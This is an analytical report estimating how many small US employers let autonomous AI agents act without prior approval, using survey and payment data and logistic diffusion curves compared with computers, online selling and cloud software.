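# How fast small businesses will delegate operations to autonomous AI agents

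## What counts as delegating operations to an agent

An AI agent is software, usually built around a large language model, that carries out multi-step tasks by using other software. It might read an email, look up a customer, find a gap in the calendar and send a confirmation. Vendors sell agents to small businesses for this kind of office work. A business that buys one still has to decide how much the agent may do on its own, and a business can use AI every day without letting it act on the firm's behalf.

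A plumbing firm with 12 employees might handle 400 customer messages, 150 jobs with an invoice for each, 120 supplier bills and two payroll runs in a month. If the office manager asks a chatbot to soften a reply to an angry customer or explain a line on a supplier's bill, the firm is using AI but has not delegated operations, because she still sends every message and the owner still pays every bill. The firm does delegate operations if the owner connects an agent to the inbox, calendar and bank account and tells it to book jobs and pay any bill under $500 from a known supplier. The agent could then commit the firm to a Tuesday morning visit when no plumber is free, or lose $480 by sending it to the wrong account, before anyone has looked.

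### Agent, function and operational authority

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers measure such systems, notes that computer scientists have used the term in conflicting ways since the 1970s and that the leading AI companies still define it differently. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic emphasizes a language model directing its own process and use of tools. A product that plans its own steps but asks for permission before every payment fits Anthropic's wording better than OpenAI's.

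A forecast about small firms needs a looser definition that is easier to check. Here, an agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task of several steps, rather than only answering a question. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026), a position paper on small and medium-sized companies, uses nearly the same definition. It excludes chat windows that only answer questions and distinguishes agents from older automation that repeats fixed steps. A system that reads a customer's message, checks the calendar, offers two slots and books one of them is therefore an agent. The standing order that pays the plumbing firm's van lease each month is not, even though nobody approves the payment, and neither is a website widget that recites opening hours.

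A function is one area of a firm's operations, such as scheduling, replying to customers, invoicing, paying bills, purchasing, pricing, bookkeeping or payroll. Operational authority is permission to bind the firm, change its commitments, move its money or alter its records without a person approving each action.

What an agent is allowed to do is separate from what it is able to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that autonomy is a design decision, because a developer can use the same model, tools and surroundings to build an agent that consults its user before every action or one that hardly ever does. The paper also distinguishes autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which grows with the tools an agent can use. For example, an agent that has only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy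 and low agency. The plumbing firm might well choose the reverse, an agent that has the bank login and the payroll file but needs the owner's approval to complete anything.

Their argument shows that an agent's autonomy need not match its capability, but not how much the two differ in practice. Any forecast depends heavily on that difference. If owners hand over authority as soon as agents are good enough, progress in AI will determine how fast they delegate. If they wait for insurance, or for a neighbour's good experience, better models alone will not speed up delegation much.

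### Five levels of delegation

The firm's 120 supplier bills show how authority can pass to an agent in steps.

| Level | What the agent does with a bill | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Advises: explains a charge or points out a high price | Enters the bill and pays it |
| 1 | Prepares the payment: reads the bill, matches it to a job, fills in the form | Checks the form and sends the money |
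| 2 | Pays after approval | Approves each payment before the money moves |
| 3 | Pays within limits that the owner has set | Reviews payments afterwards and approves any outside the limits |
| 4 | Runs payables and reports exceptions | Handles the exceptions |

Levels 1 and 2 both leave a person with 120 decisions a month. At level 2, every payment has an approval gate, where the agent must stop until a person agrees. Level 3 removes most of the gates. If the owner lets the agent pay known suppliers up to $500 when the bill matches an order, and 100 of the 120 bills qualify, the owner approves only the remaining 20 payments and reads through a list of the other 100 on Friday afternoon. At level 4, the owner no longer reads that list. The agent decides when to pay, queries a duplicate with the supplier and chases a missing credit note, and the owner hears about a bill only when the agent cannot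 settle it.

Operational authority starts at level 3, where a mistake can affect people outside the business before anyone has had the chance to stop it. The boundary is less clear in practice. An owner who clicks "approve" 120 times without reading formally has a level 2 system, but with much less protection than level 2 implies. Permissions are still the better basis for classification, because a survey or a software log can record who had to approve a payment but can hardly record whether that person was paying attention.

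Scales like this are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, traces them to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. It also cites the levels of driving automation as a scale that became a basis for regulation. The scale in *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) also runs from 0 to 4 and sorts by who holds authority, but it covers writing software.

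The same level number can mean different things on different scales. On Koch and Wellbrock's six-level scale, a level 3 agent uses tools with human approval, which is level 2 in the table. Their level 4 agent completes standard cases under supervision and passes the rest to a person, which is level 3 in the table. Feng and colleagues' scale starts at 1 and defines levels by the user's role. An agent at their level 4 asks for approval only for specified risky actions, which is about level 3 in the table. A vendor who advertises "level 3 autonomy" may therefore be selling a product that requires approval before every payment.

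Koch and Wellbrock advise smaller companies to aim for the middle of their ladder and not to start with tasks such as high-value payments, salary decisions and legal commitments. Their paper contains no field study, so it doesn't show what firms are doing.

### Adoption, depth and authority

People discussing AI in business often confuse three quantities. The adoption rate is the share of firms that use a technology at all. Depth of use is how much of an adopting firm's work the technology does. Authority is the share of its actions that the technology takes without prior approval.

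The plumbing firm takes 672 actions a month, counting one reply for each message, one invoice for each job, one payment for each bill and the two payroll runs. If an AI system drafts all 400 replies and all 150 invoices, and the office manager checks each before it goes out, depth of use is 82% and the share of actions without approval is zero. If the firm instead uses AI only to pay the 100 routine bills at level 3, both measures are 15%. AI is involved in more than five times as much of the work in the first case, but the firm has delegated nothing. The adoption rate counts the firm the same way in both cases.

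The main official survey in the United States measures adoption. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put AI use at 17% to 20% of businesses between December 2025 and May 2026, based on a question about whether the business used AI in the past two weeks. Even adoption figures depend on the question's wording. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services", and it now asks about use "in any business function". A newer supplement covers 15 separate functions, along with changes to training and workflow, which brings the survey closer to measuring depth of use. The topics the Bureau describes do not include approval.

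Pooling all of a firm's actions is also flawed, because it gives every action equal weight. Customer messages make up 60% of the plumbing firm's 672 actions, so an agent that answered them all would put the firm past the halfway mark without handling any money. A payroll run that pays 12 people would count the same as one text message. Counting each function separately avoids this problem.

### Two questions for a forecast

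A useful forecast names something that a survey could later count. For delegation, two questions do this.

The one-function question is what share of US employer firms with fewer than 100 employees have an agent operating at level 3 or above that completes most transactions in at least one function.

The three-function question: in what share does an agent do so in three or more functions, including one that moves money?

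"Most" means more than half, so the plumbing firm meets the one-function test if an agent sends at least 201 of the month's 400 replies without prior approval. "Complete" means that the agent finishes the transaction, so a reply that only tells the customer to wait for the office manager does not qualify. To meet the three-function test, the firm might also have agents handle 76 of its 150 invoices and 61 of its 120 supplier bills. Paying bills, purchasing and payroll count as moving money, but sending an invoice does not, because it only requests payment. Payroll is awkward to measure because the firm runs it only 24 times a year, so "most" means at least 13 runs over the year. The firm can use one agent for all three functions or buy three from different vendors.

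Neither test requires a business to run itself. A firm could pass the three-function test while people still set its prices, hire its staff and approve every large payment.

### Which firms count

Employer firms are those with paid employees, and most American businesses have none. The Census Bureau (2026) counted 30.4 million nonemployer businesses in 2023, compared with 5.58 million firms with 1 to 499 employees. A plumber who works alone also has customers and bills, and may want an agent more than anyone, but in a one-person business it is hard to separate the firm's operations from the owner's personal phone use. The Bureau's survey of AI use also covers only employers.

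Official counts of small employers differ. The *2025 Small Business Profile* (2025), from the Office of Advocacy, the research arm of the federal Small Business Administration (SBA), gives 6.37 million in 2022: 5.72 million with fewer than 20 employees and about 650,000 with 20 to 499. This total is most likely higher than the count of 5.58 million because its source, described in the Census Bureau's *2022 SUSB Annual Data Tables by Establishment Industry*, includes establishments with zero employment, while the lower count requires at least one employee. The Office of Advocacy's *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business* (2026) gives 6,395,635 small employers, but probably includes large businesses by mistake, since its figure exceeds the profile's by 21,041, exactly the number of large businesses it lists on the next line.

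All of these totals include firms with 100 or more employees. *Facts & Data on Small Business and Entrepreneurship*, a digest of census figures from the advocacy group SBE Council, reports that 98.1% of employer firms had fewer than 100 employees in 2019. Applying that share to the two official counts gives between 5.5 and 6.3 million firms, so one percentage point in the forecast represents roughly 60,000 businesses.

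About nine in ten of them have fewer than 20 employees. According to SBE Council, 78.5% of all employer firms had fewer than 10, so the plumbing firm is larger than most. A forecast that counts firms is therefore mainly about businesses with no IT department and often no full-time bookkeeper. It is also a poor guide to the number of workers affected, since firms with fewer than 100 employees accounted for only 32.4% of private-sector employment in 2018.

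Definitions of a small business differ by purpose. For research, the Office of Advocacy counts any independent business with fewer than 500 employees. For federal contracts and loans, the limit depends on the industry; for plumbing contractors, federal regulations (eCFR) set it at $19.0 million in receipts. The SBA uses 102 such limits, 73 of them based on receipts. In August 2026 it proposed raising most of them and switching several industries to a headcount limit. SmallGovCon's *Comment Period on Proposed Size Standards and Methodology Extended to November 20* (2026) reported that the public got two extra months to comment. European Union figures for "small enterprises" cover businesses with 10 to 49 people, which leaves out most American employers. An adoption rate from one of these populations can be badly wrong for another.

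### Base rates and comparison classes

A base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened in comparable past cases. Forecasters start with the base rate and then adjust for what is specific to the current case. The difficult part is deciding which past cases are comparable.

To forecast how soon a plumbing firm will let an agent pay its bills, someone could look at how fast small firms bought computers, how fast they began selling online, or how readily they outsourced payroll. Each is a reasonable comparison class, meaning the set of past cases that supplies the base rate, but they may give very different answers. Suppose one technology reached half of small firms within eight years and another reached a tenth in the same time. Choosing either class would determine most of the forecast before the forecaster considered any facts about AI.

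A reference class should therefore consist of acts similar to the one being forecast. Buying a computer didn't give anyone else the power to spend a business's money. Businesses that outsourced payroll did give up some control, but to a company that employs people and signs a contract. Paying bills through an agent shares features with both, and answering customers through one shares fewer, so different functions may need different reference classes. People also remember the technologies that spread, and a reference class made up of successes will make any new product look inevitable.

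The main objection to using base rates is that AI has improved faster than any earlier office technology. Faster improvement should shorten the delay if small firms were slow to adopt earlier technologies because the products were poor. It helps less if they were slow because owners had to spend their evenings on setup or were reluctant to give anyone else access to the bank account.

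## How much small businesses delegate now

Published estimates of AI use among small businesses in 2026 range from under 20% to more than 75%, mostly because the surveys reached different businesses and defined use differently. None of these estimates measures how many firms let an agent act without approval, so that share has to be estimated from indirect evidence.

### The Census Bureau's count

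The low figures come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Bureau samples about 1.2 million nonfarm employers, splits them into six panels and surveys each business once every 12 weeks (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*). From November 2025 to February 2026 it added a longer set of AI questions. About 117,000 businesses answered, a response rate of around 10%.

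With that many answers, chance error in the national rate is small. Bias is a bigger worry, because nine in ten businesses didn't answer. Owners who ignore a government questionnaire may also be slow to try new software, or they may be busy people who automate whatever they can, and the results can't show which.

The Bureau's range of 17% to 20% for December 2025 to May 2026 is already out of date. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table that the AI consultancy Kent Applied compiles from the Bureau's releases, puts AI use at 24.6% of employer businesses in the two weeks to October 4, 2026 and 25.0% in the two weeks to November 1, up from 17.3% a year earlier.

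AI use varies less among small firms than between small and large ones. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) averaged the six surveys up to October 4 and found that 23.3% of firms with one to four employees used AI, as did 21.1% with five to nine, 22.1% with 10 to 19, 23.8% with 20 to 49 and 27.9% with 50 to 99. The rate for firms with 250 or more was 40.7%. About 98% of employers have fewer than 100 people, so leaving out the larger firms would lower the latest national rate of 25.0% by only about 0.2 points.

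The wording of the survey question matters more. Tabarrok (2026) points out in *AI and Employment* that measured adoption jumped from about 10% to about 18% in November 2025, when the Bureau broadened its question from AI use in producing goods or services to AI use in any business function. A plumbing firm whose office manager used a chatbot to soften a reply to a customer could truthfully have answered no in October and yes in December.

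The Bureau changed the question again in October 2026, after an executive order renamed the technology. The Bureau now asks whether the business used "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called artificial intelligence. The new wording may have confused some respondents, but the national rate barely changed, going from 24.6% to 24.2% and then to 25.0%.

The Census figure probably somewhat understates how many firms use AI at all. It covers only the past two weeks, and the person who fills in the form may not know what colleagues are doing. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 18% of firms reported using AI last winter, but workers used it for job tasks in 23% of firms, including some that reported no use. Workers' own answers suggest a wider gap. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) compares the 18% of firms with the roughly 41% of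 individuals who said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work. Part of that gap exists because larger firms use AI more and employ more people. When Bonney and colleagues weighted firms by employment, the share using AI rose from 18% to 32%.

### Surveys with much higher figures

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, reported in October that 66% of small businesses use AI, up eight points from 2025 and nearly three times the 23% of 2023. The report, *Empowering Small Business* (2026), comes from the Chamber's Technology Engagement Center and covers how small firms use technology platforms. Of the businesses surveyed, 41% use six or more platforms.

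Their answers about jobs also suggest that they are unlike the average employer. In the Chamber's survey, 47% said AI was creating jobs. When the Census Bureau asked how AI had affected a business's total employment over six months, 2.3% answered that it had increased, according to Tabarrok. Different wording could explain some of the gap, since "creating jobs" is looser than a larger payroll. But the difference is twentyfold, and a sample tilted towards keen users is a simpler explanation. The Chamber also has a position to defend. Its findings include small firms' worries about the cost of a patchwork of state AI laws, and evidence that AI helps small businesses grow supports its position.

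Goldman Sachs's 76% comes from a more unusual group: 1,256 owners, surveyed between January 27 and February 4, 2026, who had all taken part in 10,000 Small Businesses, the bank's business education programme. These owners had applied for training in how to run and expand a company, so they are more likely than most to try new tools. The arm of the programme that published the survey lobbies for them, and the announcement promotes a bill to fund AI training for small firms. This doesn't make the answers false, but it does make 76% a poor estimate for the 5.5 to 6.3 million American employers with fewer than 100 people.

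Academic economists have also found high rates of AI use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of their firms were actively using AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. Evidently, a firm can count as an active user even if it uses AI very little.

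Figures from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, differ in the same way. The share of small firms using AI is 17.5% in official data and 61% in the OECD's own survey, which was not representative.

British data help show which group of estimates to believe. For *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026), interviewers telephoned 3,503 businesses between January and April 2026. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that adoption had doubled in a year, from 16% to 32%. A separate survey by the ONS, Britain's statistics office, put use at 28% of businesses with fewer than 10 people in June 2026. Both surveys were designed to represent business in general, and their results are not far from the American figure of 25%. Between a quarter and a third of small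 American employers probably now use AI in a way that the owner would recognize.

### What payment records add

Bank records don't depend on who chooses to answer a survey, but they have gaps too. JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) tracks payments to more than 500 AI tools by 4.6 million firms with Chase business accounts from 2019 to 2025. In 2025, 12% of the firms paid for generative AI, up from 6% in 2024 and almost none in 2021. About 3% paid for AI marketing tools, and some firms paid for both.

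Firms that pay for AI spend little on it. Those that first paid in 2024 started at a median of about $20 a month, compared with about $50 for those that began in 2019 or 2021. Two years later the 2024 group was paying about $28. For that amount, the plumbing firm could buy its office manager a chatbot subscription, which may include some agent features. The same amount would be unlikely to cover a consultant who connects an agent to the calendar, the accounting software and the bank.

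JPMorganChase's method leaves out free tools, systems that a firm builds for itself and AI features inside other software. Those built-in features could matter a great deal for delegation. If the plumbing firm's booking software gains an agent that answers customers at night, the bank still sees the same monthly payment. The method probably also misses subscriptions that owners pay for on personal cards. The sample includes businesses without employees, which adopt AI less often than employers do, so the rate for employers alone must be above 12%.

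Payments can also overstate use, because a firm may keep paying for a tool that nobody uses. JPMorganChase does find that buying has become steadier, with about 1.7 consistent payers for every sporadic one in 2025, up from 1.2 in 2023.

Another payment index gives a far higher number. Ramp, which sells companies a platform for managing their spending, calculates the share of its customers that pay for an AI product each month. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, puts that share at 55.9% for September 2026 and stresses that it covers only the more than 85,000 businesses in Ramp's transaction sample. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) presents the index as a share of all businesses. That is too broad, because companies that manage their spending through a financial technology firm have already shown that they like new software. Within the index, small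 businesses lag behind medium-sized and large ones, but adoption varies much more by industry than by size.

| Source | Who it covers | What counts | Share | Likely error for small employers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, from Kent Applied | US employers | Any business function, past two weeks | 25.0%, to November 1, 2026 | Somewhat low |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | US small businesses | Using AI | 66%, October 2026 | High |
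| Goldman Sachs | 1,256 programme participants | Currently using AI | 76%, early 2026 | High |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives, four countries | Firm actively uses AI | 69%, published early 2026 | High |
| JPMorganChase | Firms with Chase business accounts | Paid for generative AI during the year | 12%, 2025 | Low |
| Ramp, from Benaich | Ramp's customers | Paid for any AI product that month | 55.9%, September 2026 | High |

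### From use to depth

In the Census supplement, 57% of firms that use AI had it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions. The most common were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and information technology (41%). Sourcing, production and distribution were among the least common. The functions that matter most for delegation are somewhat different from the most common ones, because sourcing involves orders and money, while writing an advertisement or thinking through a plan produces a draft for someone to read.

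Bonney and colleagues also asked firms what their workers use generative AI for. Among firms whose workers use it, 85% report writing or editing, 50% searching for information or technical help, and 47% analysing documents. These uses all fit at levels 0 and 1 of the delegation scale.

JPMorganChase found that 72% of the small businesses that paid for AI in 2025 paid for a single service, and 9% paid for three or more. In 2019, 89% paid for a single service, so use is broadening, but slowly. Counting services would miss some of the breadth of use, because a single general-purpose chatbot can help with many different jobs.

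Among firms that use AI, 66% told the Census Bureau that they used it only to assist with tasks people already do. The rest had used it to replace tasks, create new ones, or both. Of the firms that had replaced tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number. A person may still approve the results at firms that have replaced tasks.

The small-business owners Goldman Sachs surveyed were far more likely to use AI than the average employer, yet only 14% said it was fully embedded in their core operations. "Fully embedded" could mean that staff open a chatbot every morning or that an agent handles all the bookings. Because these owners were trained and enthusiastic, the 14% is most useful as an upper limit on the share among small businesses generally.

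### Agents and unchecked work

The most useful evidence on agents comes from Britain. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Adoption Research* (2026) reports that 16% of businesses with at least five employees used AI and that 7% of those users, or about 1% of all the businesses, had "agentic AI". The figures come from the first wave of a government telephone survey, in which interviewers spoke to the person responsible for technology at 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025. The 7% figure is based on 59 firms, 16% of which were still running a pilot.

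Some of the 59 may not have had agents. In follow-up interviews, few people knew the term, and very few could explain how the technology worked. Among firms that used or planned to use AI, the group of industries covering farming, mining, manufacturing and energy reported the most agentic AI, at 12%, ahead of information and communication at 10%. It would be surprising if farms and factories really used more agents than software companies, so respondents may have been counting automated machinery. Undercounting is just as easy, because an owner whose booking software answers customers by itself may not think of it as an agent.

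The same interviewers asked AI-using businesses how much human oversight they applied to the system's "outputs or decisions". Of these businesses, 67% reported significant input or checking, 84% reported at least some, and 2% reported none. Of the surveys here, this one comes closest to measuring whether AI acts without human approval.

The question about checking is still an imperfect measure of delegation. A shop that never double-checks a chatbot's ideas for window displays could report no checking, although the chatbot has no authority over anything. An owner who lets an agent pay routine bills and reads through the list on Friday would report some checking, possibly a lot, despite having an agent at level 3. The question doesn't distinguish checking afterward from approving beforehand, which are different safeguards.

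The American figures are even less useful for measuring delegation. The Census Bureau's list of examples now includes virtual agents for customer service, so a firm with such an agent should report using AI, but the headline rate doesn't separate it from firms that only use AI to draft posts. The Chamber's and Goldman Sachs's figures count use and integration. Payment records show what a firm bought but not the permissions it set.

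Researchers could ask small businesses directly, "In the past month, did any software send a message, make a booking, place an order or pay a bill that no person had approved beforehand?" Respondents could answer this without knowing what an agent is. Researchers would need a follow-up question to exclude fixed automations, such as standing orders, and to find out how much of the function the software handled.

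### An estimate for late 2026

Without such a question, an estimate requires multiplying three shares: the share of firms that use AI, the share of those firms that have an agent, and the share of firms with an agent that let it act without approval. The first is fairly well known, but the other two are judgements based on some evidence.

The low value for AI use is the Census Bureau's 25%. The high value is 35%, to allow for use that owners do not notice or do not think of as AI. The middle value is 28%, closer to the Census figure because the Bureau surveys the right population.

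**Agents.** In early 2025, 7% of British firms using AI reported using agents, and most of them had started within the previous year. Vendors have since added agents to many ordinary products. If the share has doubled, it is now about 15%; if it has quadrupled, it is nearly 30%. The middle estimate is 20%. No survey cited here measures the share directly for late 2026, and this is the weakest of the three inputs.

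**Authority.** This report assumes that 25% to 50% of agent users let their agents act without prior approval, with a central estimate of 35%. In Britain, 2% of AI users reported no checking. If all of them had been among the 7% with agents, they would have made up 29% of agent users. Some were surely ordinary chatbot users, which would lower the figure. But the 2% excludes owners who check afterwards, which would raise it, and an agent that answers customers at night is of little use if it has to wait until morning for approval.

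| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firms that use AI | 25% | 28% | 35% |
| AI users that have an agent | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| Agent users that let it act without approval | 25% | 35% | 50% |
| Small firms at level 3 or above in any function | 0.9% | 2.0% | 5.3% |

So roughly 1% to 5% of American employers with fewer than 100 people probably have an agent at level 3 or above somewhere in the business. The best single guess is 2%, or about 120,000 firms. The share would reach 5% only if all three inputs were high at once, which is unlikely unless one cause has raised them all, such as vendors adding agents without notice to software that firms already own.

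Two rough checks give figures inside this range. In the Census supplement, at most 34% of AI users had replaced any tasks, and 29% of those had replaced more than a small number. Applied to today's 25% adoption rate, these shares give 2.5% of firms. That is too high because many of these firms will still approve the results, but the count might also miss firms whose agents only book appointments, since they could report replacing just a small number of tasks. The second check uses the owners Goldman Sachs surveyed. The 14% who had fully embedded AI were about 18% of the AI users. If the same share applied to AI users everywhere, 4.6% of small firms would have fully embedded AI. This is a high estimate of delegation, since a firm can embed AI without giving it any authority.

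The one-function question from the previous section sets a higher bar, because the agent must complete more than half of the function's transactions. An agent that pays only the phone bill would fail, as would one that takes bookings only after closing time if most customers call during the day. Perhaps half of the firms at level 3 would pass, or about 1% of small businesses, with a plausible range of 0.5% to 2.5%.

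The share of small businesses that delegate three functions to autonomous agents, including one that moves money, is likely a small fraction of 1%. Most firms that use AI use it in no more than three functions, even as an assistant. In the British survey, only 29% of firms using or planning to use AI named finance as an area where they did or would use it.

Shares this low are hard to measure with an ordinary business poll. If the true figure is 1%, a survey the size of Goldman Sachs's would include about 13 such firms, and a similar number of owners misreading the question could double the result. The Census supplement, with 117,000 responses, would include more than a thousand such firms.

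## How quickly computers, online selling and business software reached small firms

Probably only about 2% of small American employers have an agent that acts without approval, so nearly all the growth is still to come. Agents are too new to have an established growth rate, but they can be compared with computers, online selling and business software, which spread through small firms at very different speeds. At its recent pace, AI use would rise from 10% of small firms to 50% in about four years. The same rise would take more than fifty years for online selling at its pace between 2012 and 2022.

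### The adoption curve

Economists usually describe the spread of a technology with an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again near the end. The most common version is the logistic curve:

A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

A(t) is the share of firms that use the technology in year t. K is the ceiling, the share at which adoption levels off. The speed of adoption is r, and m is the midpoint, the year in which adoption reaches half the ceiling. *Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) reviews decades of research that fitted such curves to technologies including hybrid corn in American states and 22 manufacturing processes in Britain.

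Researchers disagree about what produces the S-shaped adoption curve. In epidemic models, firms learn about a technology from firms that already have it, so adoption grows slowly until there are enough users to learn from. A plumber might wait, for example, until a neighbour's agent has run for a year without trouble. In probit models, firms differ in their costs and gains from adopting, and each adopts when its gains exceed its costs. A plumber might then wait until an agent costs less than the answering service.

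Anyone who assumes a ceiling can work out the speed from two observations. For each year, divide the firms that have adopted by the firms that eventually will but haven't yet, or A / (K − A). On a logistic curve, the logarithm of this ratio rises by the same amount every year, and that amount is r:

r = [ln(A₂ / (K − A₂)) − ln(A₁ / (K − A₁))] / (t₂ − t₁)

Cloud services let a firm rent software, storage or computing power over the internet. The Brussels Times' *EU cloud computing use surges, adoption triples in a decade* (2026) gives figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, showing that 17.8% of enterprises paid for these services in 2014 and 52.7% in 2025. Eurostat's surveys of business technology cover enterprises with at least 10 people. With a ceiling of 100%, the ratio of adopters to non-adopters rises from 17.8/82.2, or 0.217, to 52.7/47.3, or 1.114. Its logarithm rises by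 1.64 in 11 years, so r is 0.149. Between 10% and 50% adoption, the ratio rises from one ninth to one and its logarithm rises by 2.20, which takes 14.7 years at 0.149 a year.

A logistic curve with a fixed ceiling can pass through almost any two rising points, so testing it requires a third point. This curve predicts that 45.3% of enterprises bought cloud services in 2023, which matches the survey result for that year in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus enterprises keep pace with EU shift to cloud services* (2026).

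The assumed ceiling has little effect on the curve for past years but a large effect on the forecast. With a ceiling of 70%, the same two observations give a higher speed, 0.199, and 13.6 years from 10% to 50%. The 70% curve reaches only 67% in 2035, while the 100% curve reaches 83%. The lower ceiling fits the 2023 figure slightly worse, predicting 47.0%, and cloud use has already passed 70% in Finland, Italy and Malta. A technology at 2% or 5% adoption would provide no such evidence for choosing between the ceilings.

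### Computers and the internet in American firms

Relatively affordable desktop computers went on sale in the early 1980s. *Main Street in the Digital Age* (Buckley and Montes, 2002), a study for the US Commerce Department, cites a 1998 survey in which about 76% of firms with up to 500 employees had a computer, including 71% of those with four or fewer. The study gives no figure for the early years, so any estimate of how quickly computers spread depends on an assumption about where adoption started. If between 1% and 10% of small firms had a desktop computer in 1982, it took 6 to 10 years to go from 10% to 50%.

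Internet access probably spread at least as fast. About 67% of firms with 1 to 25 employees had it in 2001. There is again no early figure for small firms, but JPMorganChase cites research that puts internet use at work at 20% in the technology's second year and 60% by its seventh, which implies about six years from 10% to 50%. Those figures cover workplaces of every size, and smaller ones were less likely to be online. Among manufacturing plants that answered a Census Bureau survey in 2000, 47% of those with one to four employees were online, compared with 95% of those with 500 or more.

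Far fewer firms took orders online. In 2001, 27% of the small firms with internet access used it to sell, which is 18% of all firms with 1 to 25 employees. More of the firms with access, 44%, used it to buy. Buckley and Montes warn against assuming that firms move in a straight line from internet access to a brochure website, then to a site that takes orders and finally to one connected to the back office. Many firms stop partway because the next step wouldn't pay. Assuming that firms will move steadily up the delegation scale would be the same mistake, since a plumbing firm whose agent prepares invoices at level 1 may have no reason to go further.

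Industrial robots spread more slowly. They had been on sale for decades by 2018, but only 2% of American firms used them that year, according to JPMorganChase.

### Online selling levelled off early

The share of EU enterprises that sold online rose from 16.4% in 2012 to 22.9% in 2022, according to Eurostat's *E-commerce statistics* (2024). On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, that is a growth rate (r) of 0.041 a year, and going from 10% to 50% would take 53 years.

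Eurostat's survey, sent out in the first months of each year, covers current cloud use but online sales in the previous calendar year. The 22.9% therefore comes from the 2023 survey, and Eurostat's database lists it under 2023. Mixing survey years with the years the sales took place would turn a ten-year interval into nine or eleven years and shift the estimate by about five years in either direction.

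Later figures suggest that online selling has slowed further. Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) reports that 19% of businesses sold online in 2014 and 24% in 2024, based on surveys taken a year later. These rounded shares imply that going from 10% to 50% would take more than 70 years. A low ceiling on adoption would explain why this estimate grows with newer data. With a ceiling of 25%, the 2012 and 2022 figures give a speed of 0.174, faster than cloud services, and a midpoint in 2008. If the ceiling is that low, online selling spread quickly among the firms that wanted it, and few of those firms are left to adopt it.

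Curves with such different ceilings can look almost the same in the data. For 2024, the 25% ceiling predicts 23.5% and the 100% ceiling predicts 24.4%, so the survey's rounded 24% is consistent with both. Comparing countries is more informative. Lithuania led the 2025 survey with 43%, so 25% is not a limit for every economy, but no EU country had reached half. In Sweden, one of the leaders, the share was 38.1% for 2022 and 37% for 2024.

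### Business software and firm size

Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software keeps a firm's orders, stock, purchasing and accounts in one shared system. According to Eurostat's *Larger enterprises used more e-business apps in 2025*, 41% of small enterprises (10 to 49 people) used it that year, compared with 89% of large ones. The gap was similar for software that manages customer relationships (25% and 65%) and wider for data analysis (11% and 69%).

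One year of data can't show how fast adoption spread. Small firms may be adopting later than large ones, or their adoption may level off at a lower share. Both are probably true to some extent. A plumbing firm with 12 people and one van full of parts can keep track of its stock by asking around, so it has less need for software than a firm with 300 employees, where that wouldn't work.

Cloud services show a smaller gap by size. Eurostat (2025) reported that 44% of small and medium-sized businesses and 78% of large ones used them in 2023, rising to 52% and 85% by 2025. Among enterprises that paid for cloud services in 2025, 85% used them for email, 58% for finance or accounting and 30% for ERP, or about 45%, 31% and 16% of all enterprises. The cloud curve above therefore mostly reflects firms moving their email, and a curve for purchasing or accounting systems would be much lower.

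DBnomics' *Cloud computing services by size class of enterprise* (2025), a copy of Eurostat's data, includes several countries that also surveyed the self-employed and businesses with fewer than 10 people, the size of most American employers. Cloud use in this group rose from 18.2% in 2018 to 31.3% in 2023 in Germany, and from 9.1% in 2017 to 19.4% in 2023 in Portugal. Both increases imply that adoption takes about 15 years to go from 10% to 50%, the same as for larger firms. Spain's rise from 4.8% in 2017 to 11.8% in 2025 implies 18 years.

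In Sweden, by contrast, cloud use among the smallest businesses rose from 27.9% in 2017 to a peak of 34.5%, and was 32.3% in 2025. Among Swedish enterprises with 10 or more people, 72% used the cloud in 2023. Sweden is the clearest sign in these data that adoption among very small firms can level off far below that of larger firms, even where the technology is widespread.

### AI use has spread much faster

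*SME AI adoption gap widens*, an article from the international small-business association ICSB, reports that the share of small firms in OECD countries using AI rose from 7% in 2023 to 17.5% in 2025. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, that is a growth rate (r) of 0.52 a year, and going from 10% to 50% would take 4.2 years. The Census Bureau reports that the share of American employers using AI rose from 17.3% to 25.0% in a year, and at that rate going from 10% to 50% would take just under five years.

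Large firms went from 30.4% to 52.1% over the same two years. The gap in percentage points therefore widened, and ICSB stresses that small firms fell further behind. But an S-curve is steepest in the middle, where large firms were. Their speed on the same formula was 0.46, slightly below that of small firms. The gap would widen in this way if the two groups were on similar curves and large firms had started earlier.

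OECD (2026) reports adoption rates among firms of all sizes of 8.7% in 2023, 14.2% in 2024 and 20.2% in 2025. These three observations suggest that growth may be slowing, because r fell from 0.55 in the first interval to 0.42 in the second. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the percentage growth rate falls over time, but r should stay constant.

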